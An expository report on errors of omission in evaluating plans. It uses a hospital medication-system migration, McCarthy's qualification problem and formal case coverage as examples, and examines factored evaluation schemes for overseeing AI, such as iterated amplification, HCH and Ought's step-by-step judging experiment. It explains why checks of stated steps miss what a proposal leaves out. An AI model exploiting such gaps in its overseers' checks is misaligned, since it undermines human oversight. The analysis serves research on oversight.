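# Errors of omission and unconsidered failure modes in evaluating plans

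## Flaws in what a plan says and flaws in what it leaves out

An error of omission is a flaw in what a plan leaves out, as opposed to a mistake in what it says. The author may have overlooked a consequence, missed a case or set out to solve the wrong problem. Such a plan can fail even if every sentence in it is true. Engineers have developed methods for finding these gaps, and psychologists have studied why people fail to see them. AI safety researchers also study these errors because some schemes for overseeing AI systems rely on many small checks of whatever the system proposes.

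In this report, a "plan" or "proposal" is a set of stated steps, a goal, and the claim that the steps reach the goal without unacceptable harm.

### A hospital changes its computer system

Suppose a hospital wants to move its medication orders, the instructions that tell nurses which drug to give to whom and when, to a new computer system over a weekend. The project team writes this plan:

1. On Friday night, export all active medication orders from the old system.
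2. Import the file into the new system and compare the number of records. If the numbers match, the orders have arrived correctly.
3. Train the nurses on the new screens.
4. On Saturday morning, switch off the old system.

The team adds that the move counts as a success when all the records are in the new system.

The second sentence of step 2 is false. If the import swaps the doses of two patients, the new system still holds as many records as the old one. A reviewer can identify the false sentence by reading only that step. This is a stated-step flaw, an error in something the plan says.

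Something similar happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which began moving its hospitals to a new record system in October 2020. The new system sent a code number for each prescribed drug to a shared database, and hospitals still on the old system relied on those numbers to check new prescriptions against a patient's other drugs and allergies. A programming error corrupted the numbers for prescriptions that went through the mail-order pharmacy. Staff at a hospital on the old system noticed in March 2023. According to VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the department's inspector general, the vendor had tested whether the data reached the other system but had not verified that it was accurate when the receiving hospitals used it. This and related errors put about 250,000 patients at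 risk, and the VA could not tell which of them had been harmed.

Even if we fixed step 2 by having the team compare every dose line by line, the plan would still have serious flaws, all of them in what it leaves out.

A woman arrives through the emergency department at two on Saturday morning. Her doctor enters her orders in the old system, which is still running. The export finished hours ago, so her orders are not in the file, and the comparison shows no error because she is in neither set of records it compares. When the old system is shut down, her orders are lost. This is a missing case, which is a case of the kind the plan deals with that its steps do not cover.

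Real plans do cover this. In *The Prescriber's Role at Cutover* (2021), Alberta Health Services told doctors at fifteen Canadian sites when their site's pharmacy would close before the switch to the new system, which was 3 p.m. at fourteen of them. Once the new system started at 5 a.m. the next day, doctors had to enter any medication orders made after the pharmacy closed themselves, and review all their patients' orders that same day.

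Meanwhile, the hospital's pharmacy restocks the drug cabinets on the wards every night from a list the old system prints. Nobody on the project team knows this. On Saturday night there is no list, and by Sunday the cabinets are running low. This is an unconsidered consequence, an effect that a step in the plan has on something the plan never deals with. McLaren's *Cerner Go-Live Key Times* (2018), an hour-by-hour sheet for an American hospital group's own switch, includes a separate line for the cabinets, with staff adding patients to them by hand two hours beforehand.

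The consequences were more serious at the VA. When its new system could not match an order to a clinic or laboratory, it put the order in a holding queue without warning the doctor. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders went astray this way in about the first eight months. The VA's clinical reviewers identified 149 cases of harm to patients, two of them major. In one of the major cases, nobody scheduled psychiatric follow-up for a patient at risk of suicide. The inspectors found no evidence that the vendor had given the VA usable information about the queue before launch, though the VA's deputy secretary disputed this. If the inspectors are right, staff could not have discovered the queue by reading their own launch plan, however carefully they read it.

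The hospital's last omission is in its definition of success. The team set out to transfer records, but patients need to get every dose. Every record can arrive intact and a patient can still miss her insulin at eight o'clock because a nurse cannot log in. This is a wrong framing, where the plan reaches its stated goal but that goal is not the one that matters. A wrong framing also tends to lead to the other omissions. If the team had written "no patient misses a dose" at the top of the page, they would have had a better chance of thinking about the woman who came in at two.

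The VA now reports on both sorts of goal. Its deputy secretary said in November 2026 that prescription transfers were more than 99.9 percent accurate and that launches since the start of that year had brought no critical patient safety issues (MeriTalk, *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track*, 2026). The VA's early troubles may not have been typical. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, describes a study of Medicare data that found no association between changing record systems and a composite measure of adverse safety events.

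### Can a reviewer point to a false sentence?

A reviewer can tell a flaw in a stated step from an omission by checking whether any sentence in the plan is false. There is a false sentence behind the swapped doses but none behind the case of the woman admitted at two, since the export does take every order active on Friday night and the old system does go off on Saturday. The wrong framing doesn't involve a false sentence either, though this is less obvious. "The move counts as a success when all the records are in the new system" stipulates what success means, and a stipulation can be bad without being false.

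Every plan at least implies that its steps will reach the goal without unacceptable harm, and any serious omission makes that claim false. Showing that it is false reveals only that something is wrong somewhere, so the test excludes this claim and requires a more specific false sentence.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used an old puzzle to work through the logic. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a solver suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If bridges are excluded, the solver proposes a helicopter. When shown the standard solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak, have no oars, or meet a sea monster.

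McCarthy points out that adding "there is a bridge upstream and the boat has a leak" to the puzzle contradicts nothing in it but invalidates the solution. In ordinary deduction, whatever follows from a set of statements still follows when somebody adds another, so the solution never followed from the text alone. It relied on a convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common sense supply. McCarthy argues that this convention works as a rule of inference in a puzzle but yields only a conjecture for someone actually standing on a riverbank. A hospital's plan rests on the same conjecture, which is usually left unstated.

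Suppose the team adds this sentence to step 1: "These are all the orders that will be active on Saturday." The woman's missing orders make the sentence false, so under a literal reading of the test, the omission becomes a stated-step flaw. A sentence like this is a coverage claim, which says that a list of cases, consequences or risks is complete.

A reviewer can confirm every order on the hospital's list without checking whether the list is complete. Russell made a similar point in *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, lectures he gave in 1918. Someone who had recorded every particular fact in the universe would still have to add that these were all the particular facts there are, because no entry in the record contains that information. To refute the coverage claim, the reviewer has to find a missing order. Writing the claim down puts the flaw in the text, but the reviewer still has to do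 the same work to find it, so it makes sense to go on counting such cases as omissions. Writing it down still has some value because it gives a reviewer something to attack.

The opposite habit is to leave the list open. Connect Care's *Cutover Processes*, the manual for the Alberta system, says that the orders missing after launch "include but are not limited to" those it lists, such as wound care orders. That wording remains true if the list omits an item, but it doesn't help anyone find the omitted item. The instruction just before it, to compare each patient's old orders with the new ones, does help.

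### Intuition proposes, small checks evaluate

AI researchers came to this subject from a different problem, which is how to train AI systems to do work that no person can judge directly, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A system cannot learn to do such work well without feedback on its performance. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question that is too big into subquestions, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the answers. If the person and the copies together do better than one copy alone, the model can be trained to produce their joint answer in one go. Copies of the improved model then assist the person in the next round. The model answers at random at the start, so the person does all the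 work, but later the person mostly coordinates.

The method worked on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, and Christiano and colleagues said the experiments did not show whether people can split up real tasks.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version of the process. A person answers a question with the help of a copy of themselves, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, gives a more concrete version. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can hand tasks to a hundred fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and, if the process repeats,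 another hundred copies. According to the factored cognition hypothesis, such arrangements of small, mostly independent tasks can answer even very hard questions, although nobody in them sees all of the work.

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan became a standard difficulty for the factored cognition hypothesis because his account of solving a puzzle does not sound like a tree of subquestions. *Intuition*, a post in a series on factored cognition, quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raising the example on a podcast. An acquaintance gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house *x* have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. When asked how he did it, he said that he knew on hearing the problem that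 the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came.

Checking the answer is easier than finding it. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 203 × 204 / 2, which is 20,706. The numbers from 205 to 288 add up to (288 × 289 − 204 × 205) / 2, which is also 20,706. Two people who don't know about continued fractions could do one sum each, and a third could compare the results.

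In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu makes the same distinction. Zhu grants that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them, but sees no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

Some of the mystery may be exaggerated. A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* points out that the street puzzle reduces quickly to Pell's equation, which has a textbook solution using continued fractions. Setting the two totals equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2*n* + 1)² − 8*x*² = 1. An experienced mathematician might see all that within a minute. The reply also cites Berndt, who has proved each of the 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. But *Intuition* argues that all thinking consists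 mostly of hidden steps, and that Ramanujan merely had longer ones, which came from talent and long experience. A tree of people with fifteen minutes each has no obvious way to acquire them. The two sides disagree about how Ramanujan found his results, but neither doubts that others can check them.

That suggests having the AI system make proposals by any means it has, including trained intuition, and using the tree of small questions only to evaluate them. Christiano and colleagues leaned this way. For many important applications, they expected the person and the assistants to supply a reward for a separate learner to try to maximise, rather than answers for it to copy.

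The street puzzle makes this arrangement look better than it is, though, because it states in full what an answer must satisfy. Once the two sums agree, nothing is left to check about house 204. A plan for a hospital or a city comes with no such statement. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a public transit system. They start by asking which design is more useful, which costs less, and what risks or possible problems each one has. They then divide usefulness and cost into two dozen smaller questions on topics such as delays, bottlenecks and interest rates. They don't divide the question about risks, and the list it appears in ends with an ellipsis.

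Perhaps the search for omissions could also be divided into many small checks. But a check on a stated cost can start from what the plan says, while a check for an unlisted risk has nothing comparable to start from. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes from which one fact had been deliberately removed, and its title suggests that this difference matters in practice. It is unclear whether many small checks can judge what a proposal never mentions.

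## Why checking every stated step leaves omissions in place

### How step checking works

In a step check, a reviewer, human or machine, judges one stated step and sees only that step and what it depends on. For step 2 of the hospital's plan, the reviewer would see the claim that matching record counts show the orders arrived correctly, along with step 1, which produces the file. The reviewer judges the step sound or unsound, usually with a reason, and other reviewers do the same for the remaining steps. Factored evaluation judges a plan by combining the verdicts of reviewers who each see only a small part of it. The simplest way to combine them is to pass the plan if every step passes.

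Researchers already build proof checkers along these lines. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), an AI verifier receives one assertion, a proposed proof of it and some context, with instructions to verify only that proof. The verifier may rely on an established theorem that the proof cites, but it must confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold in this case. If it rejects the proof, it identifies the step that fails and classifies the error as a real gap, a harmless skipped step or a wrong justification that is easy to repair.

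The method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) is more demanding. It splits a proof into an ordered sequence of steps and tries to write a longer version of each, keeping the same reasoning and conclusion. If it can't produce a valid one, it treats the step as suspect.

Checks like these find some omissions. When a proof contains a conclusion without support, a reviewer who looks for the support will see that it's missing. It is harder to notice that the hospital's plan omits the woman admitted at two on Saturday morning, because the plan contains no conclusion about her for a reviewer to check.

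### Two hospitals with the same plan

Suppose two hospitals adopt the same plan, with step 2 corrected so that staff compare every dose. At the first hospital, a separate pharmacy computer prints the nightly list for restocking the drug cabinets. At the second, the old record system prints it. If restocking the cabinets is the only thing that could go wrong, the plan is safe at the first hospital, but the cabinets at the second run low by Sunday.

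Suppose reviewers at both hospitals check every stated step without error. They correctly confirm that the export takes every order active on Friday night, that the comparison would catch a swapped dose, and that the old system goes off on Saturday. Neither plan mentions cabinets, so the reviewers reach the same verdicts at both hospitals, and their overall verdict is wrong at one of them.

More careful reviewers would not help, since these ones made no errors. Combining the verdicts differently wouldn't help either, because any rule that uses only the verdicts, such as a majority vote or a weighted score, must give the same output when the verdicts are the same. To tell the two hospitals apart, somebody has to ask where the restocking list comes from, and nothing in the plan prompts that question.

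The hospitals could add one last check, asking whether the four steps together reach the goal without unacceptable harm. This check gives one person the original task of judging the whole plan. A strict reviewer, who accepts only what follows from the steps, would have to answer no at both hospitals, because nothing in the steps rules out a problem with the cabinets or a power cut. The same standard would reject every practical plan. A more lenient reviewer, who fills in the background from common sense, could pass the first hospital and fail the second, but only after thinking of the cabinets.

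### Deleting wrong entries doesn't restore missing ones

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument for lists in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They study AI models that write answer keys and test suites for other AI systems, but their reasoning applies to any list that is supposed to be complete, such as a list of a plan's failure modes (the specific ways it can go wrong).

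Precision and recall are two ways to score a list. Precision is the share of listed items that belong there, so a wrong entry lowers it. Recall is the share of items that should be listed that actually appear, so an omission lowers it.

Their result, which they call Observation 2, is generous to the reviewer. It supplies a perfect judge who can say of any item the reviewer names whether it belongs on the list. It also imposes two restrictions:

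- The reviewer can ask about fewer items than there are candidates missing from the list.
- The reviewer has no coverage certificate, meaning outside information about how many items, or which ones, a complete list must contain.

Under these conditions, the reviewer can find every wrong entry by checking each one, but can't establish that nothing is missing.

Suppose a plan lists seven of 1,000 conceivable failure modes, and a reviewer asks about 992 of the other 993 and learns that none of them is real. The last one could still be real, because the reviewer would have heard the same 992 answers either way. One more question would settle the matter here, but nobody reviewing an actual plan has a list of every conceivable failure to work through.

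The reviewer needs a witness, a concrete missing item that others can check once somebody names it. The perfect judge could confirm a witness with a single answer, but the reviewer has to think of it first. Chen and colleagues point out that searching for items outside the list is the same kind of task as writing the list.

A reviewer who only deletes entries from a list of failure modes can remove false alarms but can't add what the list omits. Suppose a plan has ten real failure modes, and the team lists six of them plus one false alarm. Deleting the false alarm still leaves four real failure modes off the list.

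| State of the list | Entries | Real entries | Precision | Recall | Real failure modes missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the team wrote it | 7 | 6 | 6/7, about 0.86 | 0.6 | 4 |
| After the reviewer deletes the false entry | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| After the reviewer also deletes a real entry by mistake | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

After the first deletion, everything on the list is correct, but the same four failure modes are still missing. Chen and colleagues define each round as the old list minus the entries that the reviewer has shown to be wrong. The set of omissions is a fixed point of this process, meaning that no round changes it.

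A combined score can hide this. Chen and colleagues use F1, which is twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the list under review and the complete list. For the team's list, F1 starts at 12/17, or about 0.71, and the first deletion raises it to 12/16, or 0.75. Someone who looked only at F1 would conclude that the review was working, even though the reviewer had not found any missing failure modes.

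The table's last row shows the effect of a judge who makes mistakes, and a similar effect may have occurred in a school assessment system that Chen and colleagues ran with 43,227 scored items. Fill-in-the-blank questions needed a complete key of acceptable answers, which AI models drafted and then reviewed. With each round of review, wrong entries fell but omissions rose. The equation predicts only that omissions will stay the same, so the rise suggests that the review was also removing correct answers. Among the failed items, the commercial grader attributed 316 key errors to omissions and 33 to wrong entries. But when Chen and colleagues ran the grader again on the same items, it repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts on open-format questions. They treat these figures as a sign of which kind of error was more common, not as a measured rate, which seems right.

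Observation 2 shows that no reviewer, human or machine, can certify a list as complete under the stated conditions. Reviewers can still notice omissions by thinking of items that are not on the list. In the experiments where Chen and colleagues planted errors, AI reviewers sometimes did this, though less reliably than they caught wrong entries. Reviewers can also suggest wrong additions, which can lower precision.

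A coverage certificate lets a reviewer tell how many items are missing. Someone who knows that there are ten real failure modes and has confirmed six knows that four are missing, though not which four. The hospital can get such a certificate for its orders. If the old system shows 412 active orders when it shuts down on Saturday and the new one holds 411, staff know to look for one more. But the hospital has no such count of the ways the move could go wrong.

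### Proofs and programs that have to cover every case

An argument that *x*² is greater than zero for every real number *x* might consider two cases. If *x* is positive, then *x*² is the product of two positive numbers, so it is positive. If *x* is negative, then *x*² is the product of two negative numbers, so it is also positive. Both cases are correct, but the argument omits zero, and the claim is false because 0² is 0. A reviewer who checked only the two stated cases would pass the argument.

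A formal proof by cases must also include a proof that the cases are exhaustive. To conclude *Q* from two cases, the author has to prove "*A* or *B*", "if *A* then *Q*" and "if *B* then *Q*". Here "*A* or *B*" means that every real number is either positive or negative. That is false, so the author can't prove it, and a program that checks formal proofs will reject the argument.

This moves the work from the reviewer to the author. A reviewer who doubts the hospital team's claim that its list of orders is complete has to find a missing order. But a mathematician who claims that some cases are exhaustive has to supply the proof, and the reviewer only has to follow it, so the reviewer can reject the argument about *x*² without thinking of zero.

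Ordinary written proofs often leave this part out, so graders need rules for handling it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for step-by-step checking of difficult mathematics, instructs annotators that when the derivation of an intermediate result misses a case, they should mark the step stating that result as incorrect, along with any later steps that depend on it. The benchmark's example is a proof about all real numbers that splits them into positives and negatives but covers only the positive integers in the first case. The annotator marks the conclusion of that case as wrong. (The split also leaves out zero.) In mathematics, then, a missing case becomes a flaw in a stated step, because the step states a result for numbers that the derivation doesn't cover.

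*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a grading policy that mentions such gaps separately. Under this policy, graders should ignore skipped algebra that a competent reader could fill in, but flag a case analysis that leaves out a required range, sign or parity, and an induction with no base case. An induction shows that a statement holds for a first number, and that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Without the first part, you could "prove" that every number equals the one after it, because adding 1 to both sides of *n* = *n* + 1 is a valid step that gives *n* + 1 = *n* + 2.

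Some programming languages require the same thing of programmers. *The match Control Flow Construct*, part of the Rust Book, a manual for the language Rust, describes a function whose input either contains a number or is empty. If there is a number, the function should add 1 to it. In one version, the programmer forgets the empty case. The compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, rejects the function and prints the missing case, which is a witness.

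The compiler can do this because the programmer has declared the input's type, which defines every value the input can have. The declaration is a coverage certificate, and the compiler can compare the code against it mechanically.

The compiler's guarantee covers only the cases that the type lists. Another example in the Rust Book is a function that takes a US coin and returns its value in cents. The type lists the penny, nickel, dime and quarter, and the compiler checks that the function handles all four. The United States also has half-dollar and dollar coins, but the type doesn't include them, so the compiler reports no error when the function omits them.

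Programmers can also satisfy the compiler with a catch-all, a pattern that matches every remaining value. In a dice game from the same chapter, a player who rolls a 3 gets a fancy hat, a player who rolls a 7 loses one, and a catch-all specifies that nothing happens on any other roll. The compiler accepts this whether or not the programmer has thought about the other rolls. In its explanation of the error, the Rust project advises programmers to write out each case for types with only a few possible values. The hospital could also add a catch-all to its plan, such as "staff will deal with any other problems as they arise". The plan would then formally cover the cabinets, but the added line wouldn't help get them filled.

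Formal proofs have a second advantage, since facts the author hadn't thought of can't undo a deduction. As *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* explains, each line rests only on premises, axioms and earlier lines, and extra premises leave all of those in place. But people can still apply a theorem where its assumptions are false. A hospital could prove that its plan works on the assumption that nothing else depends on the old system, and the proof would still be valid if that assumption were false and the cabinets ran low.

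The hospital can use the method for part of its problem. Doctors enter every order either before Friday's export, between the export and the switch-off, or after the switch-off. A team that had to write something under each of those periods would have considered the woman admitted at two. But no similar set of categories covers everything that might depend on the old system, unless the last one is "anything else".

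### The qualification problem

The hospital could still try to make the rest of its plan as rigorous as a proof by writing down every condition its success depends on, such as that the restocking list comes from another computer, that the power stays on, and that the nurses can log in. If the list were complete, the conclusion would follow from the plan, and reviewers could check each condition as a separate step.

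In 1960 McCarthy proposed a computer program that would store what it knew as sentences of logic and work out what to do by deduction. His paper *Circumscription* describes a difficulty that arose immediately, which he called the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and compatible with each other. You can go on adding conditions until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another one.

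A hospital that relied on step checks would face two problems. Each condition it wrote down would need its own check, so a long list would take a lot of work. Somebody would also have to judge whether the list was complete, however long it was, and the hospital wrote the list to avoid having to make that judgment.

McCarthy turned the river puzzle's convention that nothing else relevant exists into a formal rule, which he called circumscription. A program using this rule concludes that the boat is usable unless the facts it has imply that something prevents its use.

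A simpler example in the paper starts with the fact that *A*, *B* and *C* are blocks. Circumscription adds the conclusion that they are the only blocks:

for every *x*, if *x* is a block, then *x* = *A* or *x* = *B* or *x* = *C*.

If the program later learns that *D* is a block, it can no longer draw this conclusion. The added sentence is a coverage claim, and circumscription is a systematic way of producing such claims. This is useful because a program that waited for a full list of conditions would never act, but circumscription doesn't find missing conditions. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. He suggests that a cautious program could look for more facts before carrying out its plan, but that search is separate from the reasoning that circumscription formalises.

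Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem, even though the team would then only need to claim that other failures are unlikely, not that they are impossible. McCarthy rejects a similar suggestion in *Missionaries and Cannibals*. People settle on the normal reading of a situation, without bridges or sea monsters, before they consider such things at all, so they usually don't include them among the outcomes that could receive a probability. A team that gives a failed import a 2 percent chance and a power cut a 1 percent chance gives no number to a restocking list it has never heard of. It could set aside a few percent for "something else", which would be more honest, but a reviewer still wouldn't know where to look.

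Language models have the same problem, and they can also make the opposite mistake. *ProRAC* (2025) presents a method in which a model works out how a situation changes after each action. In some of the errors, the model added preconditions of its own and then judged a possible action to be impossible, which the paper connects to the qualification problem. A plan reviewer could make the same mistake, so asking reviewers to be more alert to unstated conditions could lead them to reject good plans as well as bad ones.

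Another approach is to discover the conditions along the way instead of listing them beforehand. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) work with AI agents that carry out long tasks in interactive environments, where actions often depend on conditions that are not apparent at the start. They argue that when one of these conditions is missing, trying another plausible action rarely helps. Their method has the agent keep a structured record of its final goal, its current goal and the source of the failure, so that it can revise the plan rather than just try another action. This makes sense when the agent can fail and try again without serious harm. The hospital could do much the same in a rehearsal, but if it first learns about the restocking list when the cabinets run low on Sunday, patients may already be missing doses.

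## An experiment in which people judged arguments one step at a time

Real reviewers make mistakes, unlike those at the two imaginary hospitals. In January 2020, William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment in which people judged arguments about film reviews, seeing one step at a time and never the review itself. It is the most direct human test of factored evaluation so far. The researchers concluded that, for most of the false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence.

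### How the experiment worked

Ought picked film reviews by Roger Ebert at random. For each review, a staff member who had read all of it served as the "expert" and wrote a claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 percent sure whether the claim was true or false, and had to argue for it even if they believed it was false.

The argument was a tree, with the main claim at the top, several subclaims supporting it, and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A different expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

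The judges saw either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, along with the rebuttal quotes. They used that evidence to estimate the probability that the claim was true, from 0 to 100 percent. Judges of a main claim had to assume that its subclaims were true because other people were checking them.

At least four people judged each step. The researchers took a percentile of the judges' answers and compared it with a threshold. If four judges answered 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent, and the step fails any threshold above that. A tree passed only if every step passed. This suited the researchers, who cared more about rejecting false claims than about accepting true ones.

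The researchers built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. Of the 2,722 judgments, 1,552 concerned the 207 steps of these two-level trees. The rest concerned shorter versions of the same arguments, which had either quotes but no subclaims or no evidence at all. Without evidence, people could only guess, and their median answer was 50 percent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

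### Results that depended on the settings

At the most favourable settings, the two-level trees led to 11 accepted claims, 10 of them true. Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, was therefore 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims that were accepted, was only 0.42, because the judges' verdicts led to 14 of the 24 true claims being rejected. Accuracy was 0.69.

Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 0.8. The same search gave the version without evidence a perfect precision of 1.0, on two accepted claims, even though its judges were guessing. A precision of 0.91 on eleven claims is therefore weak evidence. Other settings gave much worse results for the two-level trees:

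| Percentile of judgments used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The first two rows do better partly because the 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer anyone gave, so one very doubtful judge could usually reject a tree.

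The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average answer was above 50 percent, even when the expert had made the claim false on purpose. Still, their answers partly distinguished false claims from true ones. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of the judges' answers, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25 percent, compared with one tree for a true claim.

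Clearer instructions might reduce the disagreement, as the researchers suggest, but perhaps not eliminate it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that oversight schemes of this kind assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, while some subtasks will probably remain judgment calls on which experts disagree. Splitting up the work can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

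### The film banned in China

To study the mistakes, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 percent. They report that nine of the 25 false claims passed. (The precision and accuracy they report for this setting are consistent with eight, and they don't explain the discrepancy.) They concluded that in eight of the nine, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

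One of their examples concerns a film that China had banned. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached a global audience despite the ban. It had four subclaims, which in simplified form were that the reviewer:

- emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history;
- emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism;
- describes its politically charged reception;
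- is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statements. None of the subclaims gives the reason for the excitement, but they are easy to agree with because the film is political, the reviewer keeps mentioning the politics, and the reviewer is excited that the film is getting out.

This omission should have been easier to catch than the hospital's drug cabinets, which the plan never mentioned, because the unsupported claim was on the judge's screen. A judge who looked for a subclaim supporting each phrase would have found none showing that the "political statement" was what the reviewer was glad about. The judges missed this omission, even though step checks can in principle catch omissions of this kind.

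The expert who wrote the rebuttal had read the whole review but could answer only with quotes from it. No short quote could show the problem, which was that the review contained no words of a certain kind. Quoting its praise for the film's artistry wouldn't have contradicted the claim, because a reviewer can admire the artistry and also be glad that the politics reached a wide audience.

One sentence in the expert's own words would have been enough: "None of the subclaims says that the politics was what pleased the reviewer." The judge could have checked it against four short lines. Ought proposed letting experts write such rebuttals, which could include supporting quotes and be rebutted in turn, but had not tried it.

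In another example, the missing evidence was outside the step. The false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as was fairly clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of the activists was a college graduate.

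The researchers describe such cases with two probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text of the review, then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The quote alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the full review makes it very unlikely. A judge who sees only the quote and accepts the claim has made no error of reasoning. The same quote could appear in a review of a film about teenagers, and the judge couldn't tell the two reviews apart, just as the hospital reviewers couldn't tell their two hospitals apart. Rebuttal quotes could help, since the evidence was written down, but they were limited to 200 characters, and the relevant context could be spread over a review of about 5,000.

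Lack of context also led people to reject true claims. Twelve true claims failed at this setting, six of them because the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. For example, one review praised a film by describing its heroine's miserable day for a paragraph, and no single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality.

### How much the eight cases can show

The researchers blamed missing evidence in eight of the nine trees, but that count is not decisive because the causes overlap. They also blamed overly complex steps in eight trees, and their list shows that seven trees had both problems. Missing evidence is the only listed cause for just one tree. In three of the nine, the main claim was not necessarily false, so accepting it may not have been a mistake.

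Complexity and missing evidence may be hard to separate. The step about the banned film was complex because its claim combined an emotion, its object and a circumstance, and the judge had to find support for all three together. Simpler steps might have made the missing evidence obvious. Ought suggested simpler steps, along with more practice and better instructions for judges, but tested none of these changes.

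The researchers classified causes only for the trees on which the judges' verdicts were wrong. Some of the false claims that were rejected may also have lacked key evidence, and the judges may have noticed. Missed absences were common among the errors, but without a count of those other cases, nobody can work out how often people miss an absence. The experiment also had no group that judged a whole two-level tree at once or read the review, so it can't show that the narrow view caused the errors.

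The researchers list other weaknesses. The same expert wrote the claim and the argument for it, knowing the purpose of the experiment. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, although the researchers excluded judgments from people who said this had affected them. The results also don't show whether two-level trees worked better than one-level trees, which matters because the method is supposed to scale by adding levels.

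I would expect an exploratory study like this to have a larger successor, but none seems to exist.

Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor there, later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the planned follow-ups. No one had replied to the comment as of September 2025.

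### Later tests with AI judges

Researchers have since tested related methods on AI models, and narrow checks have done best in mathematics. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models judge each step of a solution using only the earlier steps it depended on. On school-level word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying steps was 80 percent with this method, up from 69 percent when it saw everything up to that step. But the models also rejected more correct steps. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct solutions to competition problems fell from 96 to 78 percent. A step in a calculation usually depends on a few earlier lines, so hiding the others does little harm, whereas a claim about a film review can depend on any part of the review.

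The weakest-link rule also works better in mathematics. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a whole proof, then focus on each half and each quarter, and reject the proof if any check found a flaw. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini caught about 82 percent of the flawed proofs this way, up from about 66 percent with a single check. The share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 85 percent.

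The rule works well only if the objections are valid. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had accepted, and found that ten contained critical errors the graders had missed. Of 20 such objections from a smaller model, 18 were nonsense. Neither of these mathematical studies scored omissions separately, so they mainly support using narrow checks to find errors in general.

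In fact-checking, splitting a claim into parts can reproduce the mistake about the banned film. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had models look separately for evidence of who, what, when, where, why and how. The models could find a supporting passage for each part even when the passages together supported only a similar but different claim. Splitting reduced accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 27.6 percentage points. Checking the passages again against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy. This second check doesn't solve cases like the high-school activists, where context outside the passages defeats the claim.

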